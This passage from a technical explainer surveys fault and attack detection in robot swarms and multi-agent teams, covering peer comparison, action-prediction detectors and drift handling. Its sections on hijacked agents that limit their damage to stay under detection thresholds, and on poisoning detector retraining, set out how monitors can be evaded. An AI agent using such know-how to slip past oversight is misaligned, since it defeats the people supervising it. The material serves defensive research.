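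Comparing each day's turn with the last approved version, rather than the previous day's, solves this particular problem. The robot would then need a new test after 21 days. A more thorough solution is to let the robot learn in a separate copy of its policy while it keeps working with the approved one. Engineers test the copy regularly, perhaps every week, and install it if it passes. Gradual learning then becomes a series of distinct changes that can be tested in simulation and announced to a partner in advance. The drawback is that the robot works with a policy up to a week behind what it has learned.

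## Comparing a robot with its teammates

Testing by simulation works only while someone keeps the robots' models up to date. If the robots in a team are similar, comparing each one with its teammates avoids this upkeep. Behaviour that most of the team shares counts as normal, and behaviour that only one or two robots show is suspect. Nobody has to specify normal behaviour in advance, so the standard changes when the whole team adapts.

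The comparison can also help tell a worn bearing from a wet floor, which the simulated turn could not do. If a carrier drifts and its teammates drift on the same stretch of floor, the floor is the more likely cause, but if they drive straight across it, the carrier probably has a fault.

Most of the research concerns swarms, which are large groups of simple robots that coordinate locally, without a central controller. In *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017) based their method on the crossregulation model from immunology. The immune system attacks infections but tolerates the body's own tissue, without an inherited record of what healthy tissue looks like. The model describes mathematically how two kinds of immune cell could produce this tolerance. Each robot in the swarm runs its own copy of the model and applies it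 to its neighbours.

### The crossregulation model

Each robot first reduces each neighbour's behaviour to six yes/no features. It works these out using a sensor that measures the distance and direction of neighbours up to a metre away.

| Feature | The answer is yes if the observed robot |
|---|---|
| 1 | had another robot within 15 cm for most of the last 10 seconds |
| 2 | had another robot 15 to 30 cm away for most of the last 10 seconds |
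| 3 | covered more than 15% of the distance possible at top speed in 10 seconds |
| 4 | changed heading while moving in more than 5% of observations |
| 5 | did so with another robot within 30 cm in more than 5% of observations |
| 6 | did so with no robot within 30 cm in more than 5% of observations |

Six yes-or-no features allow 64 different patterns. Each robot sees its neighbours only briefly and through noisy sensors, so the robots exchange their descriptions and settle each feature by majority vote. Features 4 to 6 also depend on the observed robot's own measurement of how sharply it is turning, which it sends to the others. Relying on that measurement is harmless when the concern is a broken motor, but a hijacked robot could send a false value.

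Each robot then simulates a small immune system. For every pattern it has observed, it creates cells that display the pattern, in proportion to the number of neighbours showing it. Two other populations of cells bind to these displaying cells. Effector cells promote an attack on the pattern, and regulatory cells suppress the effector cells. A bound effector cell multiplies only if no regulatory cell is bound to the same displaying cell, while a bound regulatory cell multiplies only if an effector cell is bound there too.

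When few cells display the pattern, the effector population always dominates. When many do, which population dominates depends on the starting numbers, and the researchers start with enough regulatory cells for the regulatory population to dominate.

The effector and regulatory cells come in 64 types, one for each pattern. The strength with which type i binds to pattern j, its affinity, is

θ_ij = exp(−D_H(i, j) / c)

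where D_H is the Hamming distance, the number of features on which the two patterns differ, and c sets how forgiving the match is. The researchers use c = 0.15. A perfect match then has an affinity of 1, while a single differing feature reduces it to about 0.001, so a rare pattern gets almost no protection from resembling a common one.

For each pattern j, the robot adds up the effector cells E_i and the regulatory cells R_i of all types, weighted by affinity:

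E = Σ θ_ij E_i  and  R = Σ θ_ij R_i

It tolerates the pattern if R is greater than E and otherwise classifies it as abnormal.

A robot repeats this classification ten times a second. After nine seconds, or 90 control cycles, it decides that a neighbour is abnormal if it classified it that way in most of those cycles. During the tenth second, the robots vote on each neighbour. When a robot has received more than five votes on a neighbour, it records the outcome and passes it on to the rest of the swarm. All the robots then clear their lists and start again, so a robot that stops behaving oddly can be judged normal again within seconds.

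Even a healthy swarm spreads over several patterns, and some of those are rare. For this reason, Tarapore, Christensen and colleagues (2013), in *Abnormality Detection in Multiagent Systems Inspired by the Adaptive Immune System*, expect that simply counting how many robots show each pattern and flagging any pattern below a fixed number would fail. They describe their own version as a majority rule with some margin of error.

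### Detections, false alarms and delay

For the 2017 tests, the researchers simulated 20 e-pucks, wheeled educational robots 7.5 cm across, in an arena of three by three metres. In each run, the swarm gathered, spread out, flocked, headed for a beacon, or foraged (found a resource and carried it to a nest). One robot in each run had one of seven permanent faults. Three affected its front proximity sensors, one affected the sensor that measures the range and bearing of other robots, and three stopped the left motor, the right motor or both. The researchers ran each of the 35 combinations of behaviour and fault 20 times, for ten simulated minutes each.

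In the four simpler behaviours, the swarm identified the faulty robot 89% of the time on average when a motor had failed or the proximity sensors gave maximum or random readings. The rate fell to 55% when the proximity sensors always read zero, and to 32% for the range-and-bearing fault. During foraging, the rate was 84% for six of the seven faults but only 1% for the range-and-bearing fault.

Some of these misses occurred because the fault had no visible effect. Foraging robots don't use the range-and-bearing sensor while they search or return to the nest, which is how they spend 92% of their time. In other runs, the healthy robots masked the fault. When a robot that could not detect obstacles joined a cluster, its neighbours moved out of its way. A method that watches behaviour will miss any dormant fault, and it will miss a logic bomb until the code runs.

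In tests for false alarms, a swarm of 20 healthy robots tolerated its members between 97% and 99% of the time on average, depending on the behaviour. In a team of 20, a false alarm rate of 2% still means that an average of 0.4 healthy robots are under suspicion at any moment. In the two worst runs, between one and five robots wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they found the flock. The swarm flagged these robots, which were behaving differently from the rest but had no fault.

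In a preliminary test, detection took 51 seconds on average, and 127 seconds when the robots' clocks differed by several seconds. A longer observation window reduces false alarms but increases the delay. A minute may be acceptable for robots foraging in an arena, but it is far too slow for two carriers with half a second to avoid a forklift. Comparing a robot with its teammates is therefore better suited to finding one that has been behaving oddly for a while.

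### When the team changes its behaviour

The 2013 experiments tested whether the method could follow a change in normal behaviour. They used a simpler simulation of 20 point-sized robots, each of which compared its ten nearest neighbours, however far away they were. All 20 began by gathering into clusters. Halfway through, the swarm switched together to spreading out or to flocking.

In nearly every run, the robots continued to tolerate one another after the switch. In the four exceptions, the trouble had started before the switch, when two robots formed a small cluster and the rest, in larger clusters, flagged them. The robots' behaviour did change, but not by much as measured by the six features. In one run, the most common pattern for spreading out differed from the old one in a single feature, and a quarter of the robots kept the old pattern. Flocking changed two features, and almost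 no robot kept the old pattern.

Tarapore and colleagues then let one robot switch to spreading out while the other 19 kept gathering. The robots had tolerated this switch when the whole swarm made it together. This time, the robot's neighbours classified it as abnormal for more than half of the remaining time in the median run. They mostly missed it when it was stuck in the middle of a cluster.

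In 2017, the researchers also tried gradual transitions, in which the robots changed behaviour one at a time, 12.5 or 25 seconds apart, and later changed back. False alarms averaged no more than 1%. This can be consistent with the earlier result, even though one robot has to switch first, because the average covers 20 robots over 1,500 seconds, or 30,000 robot-seconds, and a few early switchers barely affect it.

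Suppose the swarm flagged each of the first three robots to switch until a fourth joined them. If the robots switched 25 seconds apart, those three would be flagged for 75, 50 and 25 seconds, or 150 in total. If the same thing happened when the robots switched back, the total would be 300 robot-seconds, which is 1% of all robot time. The low average therefore shows that robots were seldom flagged across the whole team, but the swarm could still have flagged every early adopter.

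Changes in the environment caused few false alarms. When the researchers removed the resource the foragers were collecting, many robots went back to searching, and the false alarm rate rose to 3% for the next 140 seconds. When they then put a much larger resource close to the nest, the rate was about 0.1% while the robots adjusted.

All of this work was done in simulation. In *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019) tested the method on seven real robots in three standard swarm tasks, with several sensor and motor faults. They report that the robots reliably detected hardware faults in one another, even when the swarm's behaviour changed during operation. Testing on real robots matters because real sensors can be much less reliable than simulated ones, as the TurtleBot's needless spins showed. However, the tests did not include a robot that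 had learned something useful or one running planted code.

### Wear in every robot at once

The crossregulation experiments put a single faulty robot among 19 healthy ones. But real robots that started work on the same day may all be wearing out at different rates, so there may be no healthy majority to compare with. O'Keeffe (2025) built a model for this situation in *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms*.

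In this model, an artificial antibody is a five-second recording of a robot's own behaviour. For the motors, the recording contains the robot's speed, rate of turning and power consumption. Each recording i has a population x_i, which works as a suspicion score, and it changes according to

dx_i/dt = m(p_i, W_self) · (1 + k₁ · max m(p_i, Y)) − k₂ · Σ_j m(p_i, W_j) − k₃

Here p_i is the recording, and m measures how closely two stretches of behaviour match. W_self is the robot's last 50 seconds of behaviour, W_j is the last 50 seconds of teammate j's behaviour, and Y is a library of recordings labelled as faulty. The score rises if the robot keeps repeating the recorded behaviour, and rises faster if that behaviour resembles something in the library. It falls if teammates behave the same way. The model flags the robot when the score passes 1 and discards the recording if the score drops below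 zero.

This example uses O'Keeffe's constants for motor faults (k₁ = 0.24, k₂ = 0.3 and k₃ = 1.2) and invented match values. Suppose a robot in a team of ten matches its own recording with a value of 3. Each teammate that behaves similarly gives a match of 1, and each of the others gives 0.1. The score starts at zero, and the model updates it every 50 seconds.

| Teammates behaving similarly | Match with the fault library | Change per update | Result |
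|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | none | +1.53 | Flagged at the first update |
| 3 of 9 | none | +0.72 | Flagged at the second update |
| 6 of 9 | none | −0.09 | Tolerated |
| 6 of 9 | 1 | +0.63 | Flagged at the second update |

The more teammates behave like a robot, the later it comes under suspicion, and with enough of them it never does. In the last row, the robot has a known fault, which raises its score enough for it to be suspected even though six teammates share the fault.

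O'Keeffe tested the model on simulated TurtleBot3 robots that collected resources and returned them to a base. Each motor and sensor had a health value between 1 and 0, which fell at random as the robot worked. In trial runs, the team collected the most when robots went for repair at a health of about 0.7 to 0.8. With one worn robot among ten and no fault library, the model typically detected motor wear later than this, at a health between 0.40 and 0.53. With a library built from its own earlier detections, it detected the wear sooner, at a health between 0.54 and 0.60.

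When several robots wore out at once, the model raised few false alarms about motors if no more than five of the ten were affected. With six or more, false alarms became more common, especially in the versions with a library. This was partly because healthy robots could be in the minority, and the model correctly identified them as outliers but then wrongly classified them as faulty.

In the final tests, every robot in a team of 10 or 20 was wearing out, and robots that the model flagged drove back to base for repair. Over 15 simulated minutes, the teams collected between 70% and 97% of what the same teams collect when a program that knows the true health values sends each robot for repair at the best threshold. The lowest figure came from 20 robots in an open arena, and the highest from 10 robots in an arena with corridors.

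No robot ran out of power away from the base when the robots knew their global position. A few did in tests where robots sometimes had to stand still to keep a chain of contact with the base, because motor wear doesn't show in a stationary robot. The model can also suggest which part is worn. O'Keeffe leaves malicious robots and tests on real hardware to future work.

### Twenty robots and a new route

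Suppose 20 warehouse robots fetch goods along the same route, and each can compare its route with those of the other 19. One robot learns a shorter way past the loading bay, and a week later 12 robots are using it. In a different warehouse, 12 of 20 robots receive the same bad update, which sends them across a staff walkway.

The table shows what two rules would do. The lenient rule accepts any route that at least five robots use, and the strict rule accepts only a route that more than half of the robots use. Both are simpler than the immune models but depend on the same principle.

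| Event | Robots on old and new route | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot finds a better route | 19 and 1 | Flags the one robot | Flags the one robot |
| Twelve robots adopt the better route | 8 and 12 | Flags nobody | Flags the 8 on the old route |
| Twelve robots receive the bad update | 8 and 12 | Flags nobody | Flags the 8 healthy robots |

The first row shows the lone-innovator error, in which the team treats a useful change as suspect because only one robot has made it. The third row shows the corrupted-majority error, in which the team accepts a harmful change because many robots share it. The detector receives the same counts in the second and third rows, so its output must be the same for both.

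Changing the threshold does not help. If two robots were enough to make a route normal, the better route would be accepted as soon as one teammate copied it, but an attacker would need to corrupt only two robots. If the threshold were 15, an attacker would need to corrupt 15 robots, but the better route would remain suspect until 15 robots had adopted it.

Both errors have appeared in experiments, though without an attacker. The robot that switched behaviour alone in 2013 corresponds to the innovator, and the healthy robots among six or more worn ones in O'Keeffe's tests correspond to the eight in the third row. A damaged robot can also become a lone innovator. *Rapidly adapting robot swarms with Swarm Map-based Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) studies swarms that recover from faults by searching a large prepared collection of behaviours for one that compensates, without first diagnosing the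 fault. If one robot with a weak wheel did this, its new behaviour might be sound but unlike anything its teammates do.

Robots that follow one another can spread a fault themselves, so a majority can become corrupted without an attacker reaching 12 robots. In some of the 2013 runs, healthy robots flocked with a faulty one that could only drive straight ahead, and in another run, a cluster formed around a robot driving in circles. Once the faulty behaviour became common, the detector stopped classifying it as abnormal.

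Wrongly flagging a lone innovator is easier to correct than trusting a corrupted majority, because the alarm lets the team follow up with a second test. Tarapore and colleagues suggest putting flagged robots through test cases designed for their task. For the warehouse robot, this could be a simulation of the new route, and the error would then only cause a delay. When the majority is corrupted, the lenient rule raises no alarm, so nobody orders a test, and the strict rule leads the team to test the eight robots that don't need it.

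The number of robots that changed is still useful evidence about the cause. Suppose each robot has a 1% chance of developing a particular fault on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that 12 or more of the 20 develop it on the same day is less than one in a billion billion. A supervisor who sees 12 robots change together can practically rule out bearings that wore out independently and should look for something the robots have in common, such as an update, a batch of parts or the floor. The supervisor cannot tell from the count whether a shared update was good or bad.

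### Adding a reference outside the team

The corrupted majority is a problem because the team serves as its own reference, so one remedy is to add a fixed reference. *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots* (Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier before the robots are deployed, using a standard machine-learning method. The training data are recordings of a simulated swarm that includes robots with known faults, labelled as faulty or healthy. Instead of the six yes/no features, the classifier uses plain measurements such as wheel speeds and the distance to the nearest neighbour.

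They report that this often outperforms the 2017 method and remains robust when a large share of the robots is faulty, which makes sense because the classifier does not depend on what the majority is doing. But it needs examples of the faults from the same task in advance, and like any fixed model it goes out of date when the team adapts. Carminati and colleagues also treat malicious robots as a separate problem from malfunctioning ones, and an attacker need not behave like any fault in the training data.

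O'Keeffe's library is a compromise, because the team provides a changing standard while the library retains known faults. Its weakness is that the model can fill the library from its own detections. If the model flags the robot with the better route, a recording of that route could enter the library. The model would then be quicker to flag the next robot that tried the route, which could make the route harder to spread. O'Keeffe observed a related problem with sensor faults, where a library built in two rounds led to frequent false alarms. It would be safer to add a recording only after a person or a separate test has confirmed the fault.

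Robots can also be compared by their results. Tarapore and colleagues describe an earlier method in which foraging robots compare their performance to find any robot that differs from the rest. This would favour the warehouse innovator, whose deliveries arrive sooner, but it requires a performance measure that is taken often and is hard to manipulate. The bad update could also pass if the walkway is a shortcut, because delivery time doesn't measure the danger to staff.

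The people who run the robots can also check an update before most of the team receives it. Suppose engineers send each update to four of the 20 robots first. The detector compares those four with the other 16, and the differences it reports show what the update changed in practice. If the four robots start crossing the walkway, someone will notice before the behaviour becomes normal for the team. The engineers can extend a good update to the rest after a few days. This would not catch a logic bomb that stays dormant during the trial.

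It would also help to raise an alarm when the team's normal behavior changes. If the most common route in the warehouse changes within an hour, the change is worth checking even if no single robot is abnormal.

### Teams whose members have different jobs

Comparison is easiest when all the robots should be doing the same thing. In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025), the robots spread out to watch over an area, and the right movement for each depends on the area's shape and the other robots' positions. A robot at the edge may be right to stand still while one in the middle moves. Because fixed rules would be hard to write for complex or learned behaviour, the paper uses a neural network, trained on the swarm's positions and formation errors, to separate normal from anomalous motion. It also notes that research on detecting robots that act against the team is limited.

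The 2017 foraging tests give some reason to hope that a swarm can tolerate healthy robots even when few teammates are behaving the same way. On average, about 13 of the 20 robots were searching, five or six were returning to the nest, and one was signalling the location of the resource. Often none was collecting it. The swarm still tolerated healthy foragers 98% of the time. Signalling took up 6% of the robots' time, so even if every false alarm had involved a signalling robot, the swarm would have tolerated signallers about two thirds of the time.

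Coarse features may explain some of this, since robots with different jobs can produce the same six answers. But coarse features also hide faults. The robot with the broken range-and-bearing sensor went undetected because it looked like any other robot that was searching or returning home.

Comparing each robot only with others in the same role would allow finer features but shrink the reference group. Suppose the warehouse team consists of 12 carriers, five scouts and three robots that handle charging. Two corrupted charging robots would form a majority in their group, but would stand out among all 20. The team also needs to know each robot's role from a reliable source, because a sabotaged carrier that can declare itself a scout can choose which group it is compared with.

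Comparing robots with their teammates is also less reliable in small groups. O'Keeffe found that motor-fault detection became stable only in teams of at least five, and required at least five moving robots for that comparison in the final tests. The five scouts would meet this requirement only if all of them were moving, and the three charging robots would not meet it. The two robots carrying a load together have no majority. If one turns left when the other predicted it would go straight, each differs from its only teammate by the same amount.

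## Predicting what a teammate should do and measuring the gap

When two robots carry a load, neither can check its partner against a majority, but each can learn how the other usually acts. After thousands of practice runs, the front robot could predict how the rear one would respond to an approaching forklift, then measure how far the actual response differs. The prediction takes the situation into account, and the supplier doesn't have to provide a model because the front robot learns by watching its partner.

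Kazari, Shereen and Dán built a detector of this kind in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It is designed for teams of agents, programs that learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. The 2023 version handles agents that choose from a short list of actions, and a 2025 version handles continuous actions such as motor forces. The researchers tested both only in simulation.

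### Scoring a choice from a short list

Each agent runs a separate recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, for every teammate. The network takes in the agent's own observations and actions so far and outputs a probability for each action the teammate might take next. A team of ten needs 90 networks, nine per agent.

After the team learns its task, Kazari and colleagues keep its policies fixed and train the predictors on 20,000 episodes of the team performing that task.

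Once the teammate has acted, the observer compares the probability of the action it took, a_t, with the probability of the likeliest action:

z_t = log( p_t(a_t) / max p_t )

This is the normality score for one step. The observer averages it over a window of recent steps and flags the teammate if the average falls below a threshold.

Suppose the front carrier predicts that its partner will turn left with a probability of 60%, go straight with 30% and brake with 10%. To score an action, it divides the action's probability by the highest probability and takes the log. A left turn scores 0, going straight scores log(0.5), or about −0.7, and braking scores about −1.8. Because of the division, the partner doesn't get a low score just because the front carrier is uncertain. If ten actions are equally likely, each has a probability of 10%, but all score 0.

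The researchers tested the detector in two battles from the video game StarCraft II, in a chase with three hunters, and in a foraging game. An attacker controlled one agent and the others watched it. When the attacker chose the agent's actions to do as much damage as possible, the detector's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1 (guessing would get 0.5) in all four settings. When the attacker falsified what the agent observed, the AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.

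In the larger battle, which could last 150 steps, the observers detected these attacks in fewer than ten steps on average, with a false alarm rate close to zero. The chase lasted only 25 steps, and detection took up a larger share of them. In the opening steps of the chase, the five possible moves were almost equally likely, so even a hijacked agent scored close to 0.

### Scoring a continuous movement

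A wheel speed can take any value, so there is no list of actions to assign probabilities to. One remedy is to divide each part of an action into a few levels, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. With three levels for each of nine parts, the network would need almost 20,000 outputs.

*Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) instead predicts a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve extended to several dimensions. The network outputs the expected action μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each part of the action varies and which parts vary together. An action with nine parts takes 54 outputs.

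The covariance matters because parts of an action are often linked. A healthy carrier may drive fast or turn sharply, but it seldom does both at once. When the researchers ignored these links, the AUROC for detecting an agent that acted at random fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in one environment and from 0.84 to 0.53, close to guessing, in another.

With a Gaussian prediction, the normality score becomes

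z_t = −½ (a_t − μ_t)ᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ (a_t − μ_t)

This value is 0 when the teammate does what the observer expected, and it falls with the square of the gap between the two. The same gap lowers the value less when the observer was unsure of its prediction.

If the prediction is right, the average score can be calculated in advance. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ rescales the gap so that each of its d parts has an average square of 1. The squares then add up to d on average. The score is minus half their sum, so its mean is −d/2 and its variance is d/2. Both values stay the same even as the expected action changes from moment to moment. In the four test environments, the measured averages were close to the predicted ones, for example −2.01 compared with −2.

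However, a Gaussian has only one peak. If the rear carrier could pass the forklift on either side and the front one can't predict which, the fitted peak may lie in the middle, so that driving straight at the forklift gets the best score. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation could fail when several actions are likely, and suggest that a central detector with more information may then be needed.

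### The cumulative-sum test

Since a healthy teammate's average score is constant, the observer can look for a lasting shift away from it. The 2025 detector uses the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, a standard method that dates from 1954. It first expresses each score as a drop below the average, in standard deviations:

g_t = (m − z_t) / σ

Here m is −d/2 and σ is the square root of d/2. The test then keeps a running sum:

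C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + g_t − w)

The test subtracts a small allowance, w, at every step so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long period of good behaviour can't offset later trouble. The observer raises an alarm when the sum reaches a chosen level.

The table shows what happens with an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 4 if the score drops by a constant amount and there is no noise.

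| Drop in the score | Change in the sum per step | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 | Step 3 |
| 1 | +0.5 | Step 8 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | Step 40 |
| 0.4 | None, because the sum stays at zero | Never |

Real scores are noisy, so the sum fluctuates. A healthy robot sometimes reaches the alarm level by chance, and a robot with a drop of 0.4 does so somewhat more often.

Whether the detector works can depend on the allowance. In the Multiwalker environment, where five two-legged robots carry a package together, the researchers used an allowance of 0.5, which gave an AUROC of 0.99 against both the most damaging attack and random actions. With no allowance, the AUROC against the most damaging attack fell to 0.79. With an allowance of 1, it was 0.98 against that attack but fell to 0.55 against random actions.

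The formula also shows which faults the test would miss. An action in Multiwalker has four parts, so the average score is −2 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. Suppose a worn joint shifts one part of the action by one standard deviation of its usual variation. This lowers the average score by 0.5, or 0.35 standard deviations of the score, which is less than the allowance. A shift twice as large lowers the average score four times as much and, without noise, would raise an alarm at step 5.

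For wear that grows slowly, adding up evidence still works better than judging each step alone. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar situations, includes a simulated robot whose mechanics degrade over 200 steps. At first its behaviour looks almost normal, so a detector that looks for single outliers finds nothing. According to the benchmark's description, tests such as CUSUM should benefit as the wear builds up.

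The 2025 detector keeps a second running sum to catch scores that are too high. A robot that always did exactly what its observer expected would score 0 every time. In Multiwalker, a score of 0 is 1.4 standard deviations above the average, so the second sum would reach 4 at step 5. A hijacked robot might behave this way, but so might one whose movements vary less after practice, so the test would flag some robots for becoming more consistent.

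### How much damage goes undetected

An attacker who knows about the detector can hold back to avoid an alarm. Kazari and colleagues included such attackers in both studies to find out how much harm they could still do. For the 2025 detector, the table shows the team's loss of reward as a percentage of its loss under the most damaging attack, followed by the AUROC. The percentages are calculated from the published averages.

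| Behaviour of the hijacked agent | Multiwalker | Tag (a chase) | World Comm (a chase with a leader) | Pistonball (pistons move a ball) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the most damage | 100%, 0.996 | 100%, 0.993 | 100%, 0.995 | 100%, 0.999 |
| Does damage, avoids detection | 89%, 0.929 | 99%, 0.988 | 90%, 0.992 | 91%, 0.907 |
| The same, more cautiously | 81%, 0.954 | 88%, 0.968 | 69%, 0.912 | 61%, 0.876 |
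| Acts at random | 66%, 0.995 | 91%, 0.843 | 66%, 0.677 | 18%, 0.997 |
| Distorts its normal actions slightly | 32%, 0.674 | 31%, 0.653 | 27%, 0.884 | 9%, 0.581 |

The researchers conclude that only attacks with a very limited effect can partly escape detection. The table supports this for the worst attacks, which the observers mostly caught in under five steps with very few false alarms, but the support is less convincing for weaker attacks. Random actions in World Comm did two thirds of the worst attack's damage, yet the detector did little better than guessing. The researchers call that loss negligible, but it is 19% of the team's normal reward. Slight distortions reduced the rewards of the walkers and the hunters in Tag by almost a third as much as the worst attack did, and were equally hard to detect.

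In most settings in the 2023 study, attackers had to do less damage to stay hidden. The foraging game is a clearer exception, because one attack there did as much harm as the most damaging attack, but the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for them to predict one another, or that the task may require such exact cooperation that a small change in one agent's behaviour ruins it.

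The second reason is a concern with the two carriers, because a load can tip when one robot turns slightly too early. The first should be less of a problem, since they share a load and can sense each other's movements.

The false alarm rates come from episodes without an attack, so they don't show how often a healthy agent is flagged while reacting to a hijacked teammate. The front carrier, for example, may have to swerve because the rear one did. With two hijacked agents in Multiwalker, the detector identified both almost perfectly, so it can follow several attackers at once, but this result doesn't show how often it flags healthy agents that are reacting to them.

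### Moving robots and whole missions

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* also tries prediction on physical robots. In its area-watching task, the robots broadcast their positions every three seconds, and an antagonist tries to gain sole control of one part of the area. A neural network predicts each robot's next movement from its distance to the other robots and the area's borders. Unlike the Gaussian detector, the network can represent distributions with several peaks. It learns only from simulations of normal robots.

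The researchers compared three ways to identify antagonists from these predictions. Flagging a robot after a single unlikely movement catches antagonists but also flags many healthy robots. If each normal movement has an independent 5% chance of falling below the threshold, a healthy robot that makes 20 movements has a 64% chance of being flagged. Counting the unlikely movements reduces false alarms but misses an antagonist that makes only one very unlikely move. The best rule averaged the logarithm of the predicted probability over all of a robot's movements so far.

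In simulation, this rule caught at least 80% of each of five kinds of antagonist and flagged fewer than 5% of normal robots. In 206 trials with three to five real robots, the detection rates were slightly lower, and they dropped further when the false alarm rate was limited to 1%. This is good evidence that a predictor trained in simulation can work on hardware.

Because antagonists are rare, even a 5% false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. The researchers' test data contained more than 50 normal robots for each antagonist, which at the stated limits gives about three false alarms for every correct one. Averaging can also clear a robot that was correctly flagged. One antagonist was flagged early, then made enough normal movements to bring its average back above the threshold. A supervisor would do better to keep a record of past alarms than to rely on the current label.

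An earlier version of the method detected an antagonist and two kinds of faulty robot, so here too an alarm does not identify the cause.

A robot can move normally and still do its job wrong, for example by visiting its stations in the wrong order. *High-Level Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning And Spurious Behavior Detection* (Salanova, Roche and colleagues, 2025) therefore judges the whole team against its mission. The mission is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "visit A, then B, and never enter C". A simulator generates runs that fulfil the mission and runs that break it, and a neural network learns to tell them apart.

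The network recognised entry into a forbidden zone with 99.6% accuracy and visits in the wrong order with 88.3%. Its accuracy was only 66.8% when robots entered an area before meeting the conditions for access, in a test where guessing gets about 50%. Salanova and colleagues had to retrain the network for each type of violation. It also classifies a run only after the run has ended, and can't identify the robot responsible.

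Checking a learning robot against its mission leaves it more room to change than checking it against its past movements. A robot that takes an unfamiliar route still fulfils the mission if it visits A before B. But the researchers also trained a version to recognise abnormal timing, with 91.3% accuracy, and that version might well flag a robot that has learned to drive faster. If the mission is already written as a formula, a program could also check for many violations directly, without a learned classifier.

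### Adapting to a switch

The detectors so far treat a gap between prediction and behaviour as a reason for suspicion, but in the belief-dynamics study by Naik and colleagues, a simulated robot arm adapts to its partner, a second arm, when such a gap appears. At every step, the arm estimates which type of partner it has, how likely the partner is to have just switched type, and what the partner will do next. If a helpful partner starts blocking the way, the arm changes its own strategy without anyone having to decide whether the partner is broken or hostile.

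The prediction gap is the main signal here too. Right after a switch, the error in the predicted action rose to 2.3 times its earlier value. Removing this signal lowered the F1 score for finding switches from 0.56 to 0.12, although the researchers tried this with only one random starting point.

Detection also has to be fast. All the learned methods found every switch within five steps. Within three steps, or 150 milliseconds, the best found about 86% and the worst about 30%.

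The fall in collisions from 2.34 to 1.11 per episode, mentioned earlier, did not recur in a second test with longer episodes. In that test, the arm without detection had 2.4 collisions after the switch and spent 5.0 steps dangerously close to its partner, compared with 2.6 collisions and 4.8 steps for the researchers' own method. Two other methods detected over 97% of switches but had about 3.5 collisions and spent 7 and 13 steps dangerously close. Even an arm told the exact moment of the switch had 2.6 collisions. The advantage in the first test may therefore depend on that test's conditions, and detecting a switch helps only if the arm responds well to it.

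In the first seconds after a surprise, it makes sense for a robot to adapt without identifying the cause. If the rear carrier suddenly swings left, the front one has to keep the load level whether the reason is an update, a faulty bearing or planted code. Over a longer period, though, a front carrier that compensates for every pull could help a saboteur take the load somewhere it shouldn't go.

### A teammate that keeps learning

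The main weakness of action prediction is how it defines normal behaviour. In both of their papers, Kazari and colleagues train the predictors after the team has finished learning. The 2025 paper defines a sequence of actions as normal if the teammate is following its trained policy, and abnormal if someone has made the teammate follow a different one. A teammate that later receives a better policy is also following a different one, so it will score as abnormal if its new actions differ enough from the old ones. A perfectly accurate predictor of the old policy would make this more certain.

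Neither paper tests a teammate that keeps learning, so nobody has measured how often this happens. The size of the change may matter more than its quality. An update that makes a carrier brake slightly earlier may lower its score by less than the allowance, while one that teaches it to turn in the opposite direction should trigger the alarm within a few steps.

A change in the environment can cause false alarms even when the policy stays the same. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) warns that driving onto new terrain may set off its detector, which is based on predicting a robot's dynamics. The paper suggests updating the reference for normal behaviour periodically, or keeping one reference for changes in the environment and another for failures inside the robot. Separate references would help tell a wet floor from a worn bearing, but a newly learned turn could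 still count as a failure because it is also a change inside the robot.

### What retraining lets through

The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector whenever the teammate changes, but collecting the data takes time. The 2025 predictors for Multiwalker needed 5,000 episodes of normal behaviour, and those for the chases needed 20,000. If a real carrying job took two minutes, 5,000 jobs would take about a week of nonstop work. A simulation could produce the episodes faster, but it would have to include the teammate's new policy.

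Retraining also requires someone to decide which behaviour is normal enough to learn from. Suppose the front carrier keeps a reference value for its partner's heading in a standard turn and raises an alarm if the actual heading differs by more than two degrees. Every day, it moves the reference part of the way towards that day's heading. The table compares fast and slow adjustment of the reference in two cases. In the first, the heading drifts by a tenth of a degree per day, and in the second, a useful software update changes it by four degrees overnight.

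| Daily movement of the reference | Slow drift | Useful overnight change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the gap | Never an alarm, because the gap stays below one degree | Alarms for 7 days |
| 1% of the gap | First alarm on day 23 | Alarms for 69 days |

With the fast update, the detector soon stops flagging the useful change, but the heading can drift any distance without an alarm. The slow update catches the drift, but it also raises alarms about the useful change for more than two months. No single speed handles both cases well, because the detector uses only the size of the gap.

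In this example, learning only from behaviour that raised no alarm makes things worse. Every day after the useful update raises an alarm, so the new turn never enters the reference, while the slow drift still enters it at the fast setting. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a related risk in detecting compromised software agents. Its detector updates its picture of normal behaviour from agents it has classified as normal, which may include compromised ones it missed. It blends new data in gradually to limit this contamination.

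*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) reports that gradually corrupting the data used to retrain a detector periodically can make it accept a later attack. In contrast, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that a detector trained on an industrial plant's physical measurements resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in a widely used dataset. They suggest that detectors for physical systems may be harder to corrupt than those for images or malware. This may carry over to robots, which also have to obey physics. But a learning robot's normal behaviour probably changes more than a plant's, so its detector has to accept more change.

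### Separating drift from attack

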